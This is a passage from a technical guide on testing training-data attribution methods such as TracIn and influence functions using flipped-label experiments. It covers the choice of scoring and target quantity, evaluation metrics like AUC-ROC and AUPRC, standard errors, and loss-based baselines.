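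The inverse Hessian adds a correction for how much support an example has from the rest of the data. In logistic regression, the gradient is $(1 - p_i)\,x_i$ up to its sign, with $p_i$ again the probability of the given label. This gives the formula quoted earlier, $(1 - p_i)^2 \, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, which is the squared residual times a leverage term. The Hessian in the leverage term is

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j (1 - p_j)\, x_j x_j^\top .$$

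The leverage term can place a clean example above a flipped one even when the score is accurate. Imagine emails that contain a single word each and a model with one weight per word and no regularisation. The word "watches" appears in 1,000 emails, 800 of them labelled spam. One of the other 200 is a flipped email, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.2. The word "sextant" appears in ten emails, nine of them correctly labelled spam, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9. Dividing self-influence by $n$ gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

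$$\frac{0.8^2}{1000 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.004 \quad \text{(flipped)}, \qquad \frac{0.1^2}{10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.011 \quad \text{(clean)}.$$

Retraining without each email gives actual effects of 0.004 for the flipped email and 0.012 for the clean one. The clean email has the larger effect because the model can learn about sextants from only nine others. The influence function has estimated these leave-one-out effects well, but the training loss would do better on the flipped-label test because it would rank the flipped email higher.

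### Why cosine similarity always fails on self-influence

A training example with a very large gradient can get a high score on almost every target. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that such outliers lead gradient products to overestimate influence. Pruthi and colleagues met the same problem in a text classification task, so they left misclassified training examples out of their lists of opponents. These examples strongly affected many targets and so explained little about any one of them.

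A common remedy is to divide the product of two gradients by their lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

If the attribution score is the cosine between two gradients, every training example, flipped or clean, has a self-influence of 1. Every comparison between a flipped and a clean example is then a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC-ROC is 0.5. Rounding errors may break some ties and change the measured value slightly.

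Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out this degenerate case in their paper on *dattri*, a software library for attribution. In their benchmark, gradient cosine was no better than chance at finding flipped labels (an AUC-ROC of 0.5), but it did better than chance at predicting the outputs of neural networks retrained on random halves of the data, which depends on scores between different examples. The 0.5 follows from the formula, so a cosine method would get it no matter how good it was.

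The same holds for any similarity measure that gives every example the same similarity to itself, including the cosine between two feature lists. The cosine removes length, which is what separates flipped examples from clean ones in the softmax formula. Testing such a method requires clean-set influence, where the cosine can still vary between examples. Other kinds of normalisation need not have this problem. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, for instance, divides self-influence by a sum of top-ranked scores, which differs from one example to the next.

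### How signed scores cancel

Clean-set influence also has a weakness, because a flipped example can help some trusted examples while harming others. This follows from the product of the two examples' gradients in the softmax layer. Training on a cat photo labelled "ship" raises the "ship" logit and lowers the "cat" logit on every image with similar features. This harms trusted cats but helps trusted ships whose features overlap with the photo's. Koh and Liang saw an extreme version when they used logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the target's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative.

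Suppose the flipped cat has a total score of −5 on the trusted cats and +4 on the trusted ships. Its clean-set influence is then only −1. An ordinary clean photo might have totals of +0.6 and −0.5, and an unusual but correctly labelled cat might score +5 on cats and −4 on dogs.

| Training example | Plain sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped cat | −1 | 9 |
| Ordinary clean photo | +0.1 | 1.1 |
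| Unusual clean cat | +1 | 9 |

The plain sum has the right sign but discards most of the effect, so small errors in the individual scores can change the ranking. Taking absolute values keeps the size of the effect but no longer distinguishes harm from help.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways to reduce TracIn scores to one number for each training example: self-influence, the plain sum over trusted examples, the average absolute score, and GD-class, which sums the scores within each class and takes the lowest total. They used three image datasets and three tabular datasets, with five random seeds and gradients from the last layer only. Each method flagged as many examples as there were errors. Self-influence was best at finding uniform label flips, and the plain sum was worst.

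Self-influence did worse at low noise rates and when the flips affected a single class. Part of the drop at low noise rates occurs because errors are rarer. When a method flags as many examples as there are errors, random flagging finds 30% of the errors at a 30% noise rate but only 1% at a 1% rate.

Myrtakis and colleagues blame cancellation for the plain sum's poor result, but the sign convention may also have contributed. They define positive scores as helpful but rank every signal from highest to lowest, assuming that errors score high. For the plain sum, that order puts the most helpful examples first. Their result is therefore good evidence for self-influence on uniform flips, but weaker evidence against clean-set influence.

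In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tried two alternatives to averaging scores over trusted examples and layers. Rank orders all the training examples separately for each trusted example and layer, then adds up the ranks. Vote uses the same orderings, but gives $k$ votes to the most harmful training example in each, $k - 1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. Both methods limit how much a single huge score can contribute, and both ignore trusted examples that the model gets wrong.

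Vitel and Chhabra judged the scores by removing the 30% of training examples scored as most harmful, retraining, and measuring accuracy on language tasks. On the language model Mistral 7B, voting moved TracIn on the output layer from 12th place to first in their ranking of configurations. It also raised the win rate of DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, from 0.69 to 0.84 on the first eight layers. But voting made cosine scores worse, probably because the cosine already limits the effect of large gradients and so had less to gain.

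Researchers also disagree about which trusted examples to include. Vitel and Chhabra's methods keep only those that the model classifies correctly, while *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* keeps only the misclassified ones. In that study, flipped examples tended to get higher scores on both handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The two studies use different models and different ways of combining scores, so comparing their results does not show which selection is better.

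### The target quantity can reverse a comparison

So far, the score has estimated an effect on the loss, but it can also estimate an effect on another output of the model, the target quantity. This choice changes even self-influence. In the softmax layer, if the target quantity is the logit of the given label, the self-influence becomes $(1 - p)\lVert h \rVert^2$. The residual is no longer squared, so the feature length affects the score relatively more.

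In September 2026, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* measured how much the target quantity matters for clean-set influence. It trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% uniform label flips and used another 5,000 images, 500 per class, as the trusted set. The three target quantities were:

- trusted loss, the loss on the trusted image with its sign reversed so that higher is better
- target logit, the logit of the correct class
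- hard margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes

The study paired each of them with three methods. GradSim multiplies the gradients of the final model, TracIn sums these products over checkpoints, and LiSSA approximates the influence function by estimating the effect of the inverse Hessian in many small steps. The table shows averages over three training seeds with the same corruption mask. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a chance level of 0.20 here. The last two columns give the share of flips among the 10% of training images ranked most harmful and the percentage-point change in test accuracy after removing those images and retraining.

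| Method | Target quantity | AUPRC | AUC-ROC | Flips in top 10% | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | trusted loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | 51.1% | +0.62 |
| GradSim | target logit | 0.345 | 0.598 | 38.9% | −0.45 |
| GradSim | hard margin | 0.402 | 0.638 | 51.4% | +0.24 |
| TracIn | trusted loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 53.7% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | target logit | 0.602 | 0.716 | 83.1% | +3.20 |
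| TracIn | hard margin | 0.468 | 0.604 | 70.4% | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | trusted loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | 65.1% | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | target logit | 0.421 | 0.642 | 49.2% | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | hard margin | 0.587 | 0.742 | 78.1% | +2.21 |
| Random order | none | 0.198 | 0.497 | 19.7% | −1.67 |

Replacing trusted loss with the target logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 and lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. A researcher who tested only one score would rank TracIn last of the three methods with trusted loss but first with the target logit. The standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.031 for these four results, so differences between training runs do not explain the reversal.

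With trusted loss, more than half of TracIn's top 10% are flips, against 20% by chance, yet its AUC-ROC is 0.501, about what a random ranking would get. Flips must therefore rank below clean images, on average, in the rest of the list. Vitel and Chhabra found a similar pattern in a small Llama language model, where mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking. Cancellation could produce this pattern, since a flip that helps more trusted images than it harms ends up at the wrong end.

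The accuracy gains broadly follow the share of flips in the top 10%. Filtering by TracIn with the target logit removed about 3,740 flips and 760 clean images, which lowered the noise rate from 20% to 13%. Filtering by trusted loss lowered it only to about 16%. The smaller gains are less certain. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, but removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.83. Removing fewer images should not do more damage, so differences of a point or two may come from retraining. The gain of 3.20 points is much harder to explain that way, since its standard deviation across seeds was 0.22.

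The target logit remained the best choice for TracIn at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and on three other network architectures. The results for LiSSA were less consistent. On ResNet-18, trusted loss did better than the hard margin at a 5% noise rate (an AUPRC of 0.289 against 0.128) but worse at 20%.

The gradients of the trusted images may be part of the reason. The gradient of the loss contains the residual $p - y$, which shrinks towards zero as the model fits an image, so the sum over the trusted set depends mostly on the few images that the model fits badly. The gradient of the target logit has no such factor, so well-fitted images still contribute. This explanation is incomplete at best, because it applies to all three methods, yet GradSim and LiSSA did worse with the target logit than with trusted loss.

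Two methods can disagree in this way even when both estimate their target quantities correctly. The same study used logistic regression on small images of clothing and calculated exactly how one training step on each example would change each target quantity. It compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.75 between the rankings by loss and by hard margin, but only 0.41 between the rankings by loss and by logit. When the study fine-tuned language models on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the best target quantity also varied with the type of error.

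A flipped-label test evaluates a method together with a target quantity, a way of combining scores and a choice of layers. A claim that TracIn beats LiSSA, or the reverse, means little without these details. Self-influence for the training loss is the best default because it needs no trusted data and allows comparison with most earlier work. If trusted examples are available, the experimenter should also report clean-set influence for trusted loss, the target logit and the hard margin for every method. Reporting only each method's best result would amount to tuning on the flipped-label mask.

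## Measuring how well the scores separate flipped from clean examples

Most studies use AUC-ROC to summarise how well the scores separate flipped from clean examples, which depends on how the scores rank the whole training set. A person looking for wrong labels inspects only the top of the ranking, where a method can do well despite a poor AUC-ROC.

### The ROC curve and AUC-ROC

Suppose someone flags every training example whose score is at or above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of flipped examples that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that do. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise to 1. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and AUC-ROC is the area under it.

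Suppose three of ten training examples have flipped labels. The flipped examples score 9, 7 and 3, and the clean ones score 8, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. That makes 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one flipped and one clean example. The flipped example with score 9 ranks above all seven clean ones, the one with 7 ranks above six, and the one with 3 ranks above four. The flipped example ranks higher in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of the 21 pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

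The area under the curve is the same number. Each clean example moves the curve 1/7 to the right, at a height equal to the share of flipped examples that score higher. The height is 1/3 for the clean example with score 8, 2/3 for those with scores 5 and 4, and 1 for the other four. These heights add up to 17/3, and dividing by 7 gives 17/21.

A tie counts as half a win. If the clean example with score 8 had scored 7 instead, it would tie with one flipped example, and the AUC-ROC would be 17.5/21, or 0.83. Ties need more care in statistics that cover only the top of the ranking, because the software must put tied examples in some order. If the data file lists the flipped examples first and the software keeps the file order for ties, even a method that gives every example the same score appears to find every flip. Shuffling the examples before sorting prevents this.

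A random ranking gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, usually because of a sign error. Reversing the ten-example ranking gives 4/21, or 0.19.

### How the noise rate changes precision

Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are flipped. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the flipped examples and 20% of the clean ones in a training set of 1,000. These two rates fix one point on the ROC curve whatever the noise rate, but the precision varies enormously:

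| Noise rate | Flipped examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% |
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 73% |

At a 1% noise rate, a person would check about 26 flagged examples for each wrong label found. A test with 10% or 20% of labels flipped can therefore make a method look much more useful than it would be on a dataset with few errors, even if its AUC-ROC stays the same.

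### AUPRC

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall (the true positive rate). A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each flipped example. In the ten-example ranking, the flipped examples are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the AUPRC is 0.72. Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines gives a slightly different value.

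McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Let $\pi$ be the noise rate and $t$ the score of a randomly chosen flipped example. Let $F(t)$ be the false positive rate at threshold $t$, and $R(t)$ the share of all training examples that score at least $t$. Then

$$\text{AUC-ROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{R(t)}\right],$$

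where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over flipped examples. $R(t)$ is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives more weight to clean examples placed there.

They also proved what happens when a method corrects one mistake by swapping a clean example with the flipped example directly below it. AUC-ROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap occurs, while AUPRC rises more for a swap nearer the top. The ten-example ranking has two such mistakes:

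| Ranking | AUC-ROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| After swapping ranks 2 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| After swapping ranks 5 and 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

McDermott and colleagues show that AUPRC is not always the better measure when one group is much smaller than the other, as flipped examples usually are, although many researchers believe it is. AUPRC makes sense when mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more, which depends on how someone will use the ranking. This is a reason to choose it for someone who has time to check a few hundred labels, but not for a researcher asking whether the scores are sound across the whole training set.

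AUPRC also favours groups with many flips. In a simulation with error rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly made whichever small random change to the ranking most improved AUPRC. The ranking improved within the 5% group and got worse within the 1% group. Tests on real data gave mixed results when the groups had similar rates, but mostly agreed with the simulation when the rates were far apart. If the experimenter flips some classes more than others, a separate AUC-ROC for each class will show whether a method does worse on the classes with few flips.

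The chance level of AUPRC is the noise rate, which makes results at different noise rates hard to compare. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, TracIn's AUPRC with the target logit rose from 0.329 at 5% noise to 0.800 at 40%. It fell from 6.6 to 2.0 times the chance level, but rose from 29% to 67% of the possible improvement over chance. AUPRC alone therefore doesn't show whether TracIn separated the flips better at the higher noise rate. AUC-ROC is easier to compare because its chance level is always 0.5.

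### Precision among the top k, and F1

Precision among the top $k$ is the share of flipped examples among the $k$ highest-ranked ones. It is useful when someone has time to check exactly $k$ examples. In the ten-example ranking, it is 2/3 for $k = 3$.

F1 combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of a flagged set into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If a detector flags 80% of flipped examples and 20% of clean ones, its F1 is 0.44 at a 10% noise rate and 0.07 at a 1% rate. F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so a good ranking with a badly chosen threshold gets a low F1. Some studies use a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for flipped examples and the F1 for clean ones in proportion to their numbers. At a 10% noise rate, a detector that flags nothing gets a weighted F1 of 0.85, so a high value may not show that a detector can find flipped examples.

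Setting $k$ equal to the number of flips removes the need to choose a threshold. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and Pickler and colleagues report 1 minus this value, which is the share of errors missed. The chance level for the share missed is $1 - \pi$, so it still depends on the noise rate $\pi$.

This measure can penalize detectors that return a set of suspected errors and leave the rest of the training set unranked. Confident learning, for instance, flags an example when the model gives another class a higher probability than that class's average among examples labelled with it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform flips, one version of confident learning missed 23.8% of the errors, while a margin-based score missed 7.2%. When Pickler and colleagues compared the two at the number of images that confident learning had flagged, confident learning missed 24.5% and the margin-based score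 missed 14.1%. More than a third of the original gap therefore came from extra inspections, for which confident learning had no ranking.

### The detection curve

The detection curve plots the share of flips found against the share of the ranked training set inspected. Koh and Liang plotted their spam results this way. The curve contains the same information as the ROC curve if the noise rate is known.

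Let $T$ be the true positive rate, $F$ the false positive rate and $b$ the share of the training set inspected. The inspected examples consist of flipped and clean ones, so

$$b = \pi T + (1 - \pi) F.$$

The height of the detection curve is $T$, and the area under it is therefore

$$\int T\, db = \pi \int_0^1 T\, dT + (1 - \pi) \int_0^1 T\, dF = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{AUC-ROC}.$$

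In the ten-example ranking, this gives an area of 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 0.72. Reporting this area alongside AUC-ROC adds no information, and comparing it across noise rates is misleading because the same AUC-ROC of 0.80 gives an area of 0.77 at a 10% noise rate and 0.74 at 20%. Even a perfect ranking gives only 0.95 at a 10% noise rate.

The shape of the curve is more useful than the area under it. The slope at any point, multiplied by the noise rate, is the share of flips among the examples inspected there. If 10% of the labels are flipped, inspecting 5% of the data can find at most half of the flips. In general, inspecting a fraction $b$ of the data can find at most a fraction $b/\pi$ of the flips, up to a maximum of 1, where $\pi$ is the noise rate. If a method finds 45% of the flips in that first 5% of the data, 90% of the examples inspected had flipped labels, although 45% may look mediocre.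 Pickler and colleagues draw the ideal and random lines on the plot to show how much room there is for improvement.

A single point on the detection curve does not determine AUC-ROC. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* found 94.1% of its 5,000 flips in the top fifth of the CIFAR-10 ranking. The top fifth also contained 5,295 clean images, or 11.8% of all clean images. The AUC-ROC could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on how the flipped and clean images are ordered within the top fifth and within the rest.

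### A ranking with chance-level AUC-ROC and a good top

TracIn with trusted loss combined an AUC-ROC of 0.501 on CIFAR-10 with many flips at the top of its ranking. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, its precision was 81% in the top 1%, 69% in the top 5% and 54% in the top 10%. With 45,000 training images, about 9,000 of them flipped, these figures imply the following distribution:

| Part of the ranking | Images | Flips | Share flipped |
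|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 450 | 365 | 81% |
| Next 4% | 1,800 | 1,188 | 66% |
| Next 5% | 2,250 | 864 | 38% |
| Remaining 90% | 40,500 | 6,583 | 16% |

Nearly three quarters of the flips are in the remaining 90% of the ranking. If that part were in random order, the concentration of flips in the top 10% would raise the overall AUC-ROC to about 0.61. The overall value is 0.501, so the AUC-ROC within the remaining 90% must be about 0.34, which means that a random flip there outranks a random clean image there only about a third of the time.

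If a ranking of ten examples has two flips at the top, six clean examples in the middle and two flips at the bottom, each top flip ranks above all six clean examples and each bottom flip ranks above none. The AUC-ROC is therefore 12/24, or 0.5, even though precision in the top two positions is 100%. Cancellation among signed scores can produce this arrangement. A bar chart of the share of flips in each tenth of the ranking would reveal it.

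A person who checks the first 450 images in this TracIn ranking finds about 365 wrong labels, compared with 90 in random order. But someone who uses the score to decide which images are safe to keep would do worse than chance over most of the dataset.

The best method can also change with the number of examples checked. With the target logit, GradSim had 99.5% precision in the top 1% (450 examples), which tied for the highest in the experiment, and TracIn had 97%. In the top 10% (4,500 examples), GradSim had 39% and TracIn had 83%.

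The change in test accuracy after removing the top examples and retraining is a noisier measure. GradSim's top 1% contained about 448 wrong labels and two right ones, yet accuracy fell by an average of 0.79 points after their removal, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the one *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* gives for the instability at 1%, which is that small changes in scores alter which images get removed. Almost every removed image had a wrong label in every run, so that explanation doesn't fit this case well. Measuring an effect this small would take many more retrainings.

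### Standard errors and paired comparisons

An AUC-ROC computed from a limited number of flips is an estimate. The Hanley-McNeil formula approximates its standard error from the AUC-ROC itself ($A$), the number of flipped examples ($m$) and the number of clean ones ($c$).

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (c-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{m\,c}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

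$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random flipped examples both outscore one random clean example. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one random flipped example outscores two random clean examples, a definition adapted from the statistics software company GraphPad.

For an AUC-ROC of 0.80 with 100 flipped and 900 clean examples, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 2.64 and 63.9. Dividing their sum by 90,000, the product of the two class sizes, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.027. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.75 to 0.85.

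| Flipped | Clean | Standard error at AUC-ROC 0.80 | Standard error at AUC-ROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Adding clean examples barely helps when there are only 100 flips. Experimenters can use the formula before training to decide how many labels to flip. Medical researchers use it similarly. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* used it to check whether 193 patients were enough to evaluate a blood test, and accepted an expected standard error of 0.047.

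Unlike the formula, DeLong's method uses the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two methods on forty sets of drug-screening results. They agreed closely, with the largest differences in two sets that had only 8 and 16 active compounds.

Both calculations treat the examples as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley-McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from the same patient. Near-duplicate training images create the same problem because their scores are correlated.

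Comparing two methods on the same mask and the same trained model is more precise than the separate standard errors suggest. A flip that is easy for one method is often easy for the other, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between two such estimates as

$$V(A_1 - A_2) = V(A_1) + V(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2).$$

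Suppose two methods have AUC-ROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 with 100 flips and 900 clean examples. If their errors were independent, the difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of 0.037 and could easily be due to chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall to 0.017, and the difference would be more than twice the standard error. Overlapping error bars do not show that two methods perform equally well.

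The bootstrap is an easy way to carry out the paired comparison:

1. Draw $m$ flipped and $c$ clean examples at random from the originals, allowing repeats.
2. Compute both methods' AUC-ROCs on this same sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

It needs no retraining and works equally well for AUPRC. For precision among the top $k$, the experimenter should resample the whole training set and keep $k$ at a fixed fraction of its size.

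McNemar's test is a quick alternative when you inspect the same number of examples for both methods. *The contrasting properties of conservation and correlated phylogeny* uses it to compare predictions about proteins at a fixed false positive rate. The test ignores flips that both methods find or both miss. If the first method finds 60 flips that the second misses, and the second finds 40 that the first misses, the statistic is $(60-40)^2/(60+40) = 4$, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046.

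### Variation between masks and training runs

The standard errors above apply to one trained model and don't include the variation in scores from retraining, which can be much larger. For TracIn with trusted loss on CIFAR-10, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.003 with 9,000 flips. The standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.025, about seven times as much. All three runs used the same mask, so this standard deviation doesn't include variation between masks.

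Using five masks with three seeds each separates the effect of the mask from the effect of the training seed. Suppose that, with 500 flips per mask, the average AUC-ROCs for the five masks are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and that the standard deviation between seeds for the same mask is 0.015. The five averages have a variance of 0.00025. Seed noise accounts for $0.015^2/3$, or 0.000075, of this. The remaining 0.000175 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.013 between masks, which is about the same as the standard deviation between seeds.

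The standard error of the overall average is the standard deviation of the five mask averages divided by $\sqrt{5}$, which is 0.007. Treating the 15 runs as independent would give about 0.005, which is too small because runs with the same mask have the same flipped examples, some easier to find than others. The variation between masks already includes the effect of randomly choosing which examples to flip, so adding the Hanley-McNeil error would count that effect twice.

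Papers should state what changes between runs and what their error bars show. In *DataInf*, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 20% of the labels in four text classification datasets and drew 95% confidence intervals from 20 independent runs. An interval for the average of 20 runs extends only about half a standard deviation on each side, so most individual runs fall outside it. It suits comparisons of methods' average performance, but someone who will train one model and compute one set of scores needs the standard deviation.

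Nguyen and colleagues examined how much a result can depend on the training run. In the same small digit and CIFAR-10 training sets as their leave-one-out experiment, they changed 10% of the labels to the highest-scoring wrong class. Ten training runs with five checkpoints each gave them 50 models per dataset. For each model, they ranked the training images by self-influence and recorded the share of flipped labels found at each point in the ranking. That share varied widely between models, so a researcher who trained only one model could have reported a good or a poor result for the same method.

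The digit data had only 15 flips and the CIFAR-10 data only 50, so finding one more flip adds 6.7 or 2 percentage points, respectively. The range between the best and worst of many models exaggerates the typical difference between them. For 50 independent, normally distributed results, the range averages about 4.5 standard deviations. Larger training sets with thousands of flips should give steadier results, although the CIFAR-10 figures for TracIn show that training seeds still matter with that many flips.

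Nguyen and colleagues also averaged each image's score over the 50 models and ranked the images once by these averages. This differs from computing a statistic for each model and averaging the statistics. Averaging the scores first removes much of the training noise, so the ranking often finds more flips. Suppose flipped examples score 1.5 units higher than clean ones on average, and that training noise and the differences between examples that persist across models are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores from a single model then have an AUC-ROC of 0.77, while scores averaged over 50 independent models have an AUC-ROC of 0.85.

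K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several models because the averages are more stable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the variance needs to be reported too, and they are right for this test, because a high AUC-ROC for scores averaged over 50 models doesn't show that the method works for someone who trains only one. A study that averages scores should also report the results for individual models, and should average over the same number of models for every method it compares.

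### Which statistic answers which question

AUC-ROC is the best main statistic for testing an attribution method, because it covers the whole ranking and has the same chance level at every noise rate. The precision in the top 1%, 5% and 10% should accompany it, since the TracIn result shows how much AUC-ROC can miss. Other questions call for other statistics:

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Do flipped examples generally score higher than clean ones? | AUC-ROC |
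| How many wrong labels will a person find in $k$ checks? | Precision among the top $k$, multiplied by $k$ |
| How does the share of errors found grow with the number of checks? | Detection curve, with the ideal and random lines |
| Which ranking is better when mistakes near the top cost more? | AUPRC, at a single noise rate |
| How many errors remain after as many checks as there were errors? | Share of flips missed when $k$ equals the number of flips |
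| How good is a detector that returns a fixed set of suspects? | Precision and recall, or F1 |
| Does one method beat another on this model and mask? | Paired bootstrap interval for the difference |
| How much would the result change with new flips or a new training run? | Standard deviations across masks and across seeds |

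## Baselines and controls

Experimenters can find flipped labels using many quantities that don't involve attribution. An attribution score can do well on the test just by measuring how badly a label fits its input, so experimenters have to compare it with rankings based on those other quantities.

### Random order

Checking the first 20% of a random ranking finds 20% of the flips on average. Beating this baseline shows only that the score carries some information about the labels. With 5,000 flips among 50,000 examples, even an AUC-ROC of 0.51 is more than two standard errors above chance.

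Several studies use random selection as the baseline. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) took a tenth of MNIST and gave random labels to 10% of those images. A form of self-influence found over 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% inspected, clearly more than random selection found. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) used the same setup to compare faster approximations with each other and with random selection. Neither comparison shows whether ranking images by training loss would have found as many.

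When attribution methods are compared only with one another, all of them could still do worse than ranking examples by loss. On MNIST, for example, the method from Panda and colleagues beat TracIn by 0.05% and TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections, by 13.85%. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical grounding than loss, but this doesn't show that it finds more errors.

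A good ranking that takes little compute finds far more flipped labels than random order does. In the CIFAR-10 test by Pickler and colleagues with 20% uniform flips, ranking by final training loss missed 9% of the flips, while random order missed 80%.

### Training loss

An example's training loss does not estimate what the model would have learned without that example. Koh and Liang used training loss as a baseline in their spam experiment, and any flipped-label test should include at least that comparison.

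If self-influence only matches the loss at finding flipped labels, the result doesn't show whether the attribution is accurate. In logistic regression, for example, an example's self-influence is $(1 - p_i)^2\, \ell_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the given label and $\ell_i$ is the leverage. If all examples have equal leverage, self-influence and the loss rank them identically, because both fall as $p_i$ rises. Their AUC-ROCs are then the same, however accurate the attribution is.

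When leverage varies, a clean example $c$ overtakes a flipped example $f$ if

$$\frac{\ell_c}{\ell_f} > \left(\frac{1 - p_f}{1 - p_c}\right)^2.$$

With the earlier probabilities of 0.2 for the flipped label and 0.95 for the clean one, the clean example needs 256 times the leverage of the flipped example to match its score. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, it needs about three times as much. Leverage therefore mostly reorders examples whose losses are close.

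Random flips are independent of leverage, so this extra factor often just adds noise to the ranking. It helps when a flipped email contains rare words and has pulled the model towards its wrong label. Suppose the model gives that label a probability of 0.7 and the email has a leverage of 30, while a clean email has a probability of 0.6 for its label and a leverage of 1. The clean email has the higher loss (0.51 against 0.36), but the flipped email has far higher self-influence (2.7 against 0.16). If self-influence outperforms the loss because of cases like this, that is evidence that it measures an example's effect on the model.

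*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) included a loss baseline in a large comparison covering 22 tabular datasets and four software libraries. Gradient-boosted trees are models that add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The study corrupted 40% of the training labels and counted how many of them each method found in the top 5% to 30% of its ranking. In the eight datasets with numerical targets, it corrupted labels by replacing them with random values.

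The best attribution methods were BoostIn, which adapts TracIn by treating each tree as a checkpoint, and LeafInfSP, a rough influence function for trees. Both ranked slightly above the loss on average, but all three found similar numbers of wrong labels. The two attribution methods used clean-set influence, with a tenth of the test examples as the trusted set, whereas the loss requires no trusted data. Their small lead is therefore weak evidence that they are good at attribution. Leave-one-out retraining did poorly throughout the study, even though it is exact for the removal of a single example.

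### Gradient norm and logit margin

At a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence for an example is the squared norm of that example's loss gradient, multiplied by the step size. Comparing this squared norm with full TracIn shows what the other checkpoints add, and comparing it with the influence function shows what the inverse Hessian adds, provided all the scores use the same layers.

The gradient norm is sometimes a weak baseline. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), which tested ResNet-18 on part of CIFAR-10, notes that mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones. A method that has only been shown to beat the gradient norm may still do worse than the loss or the margin.

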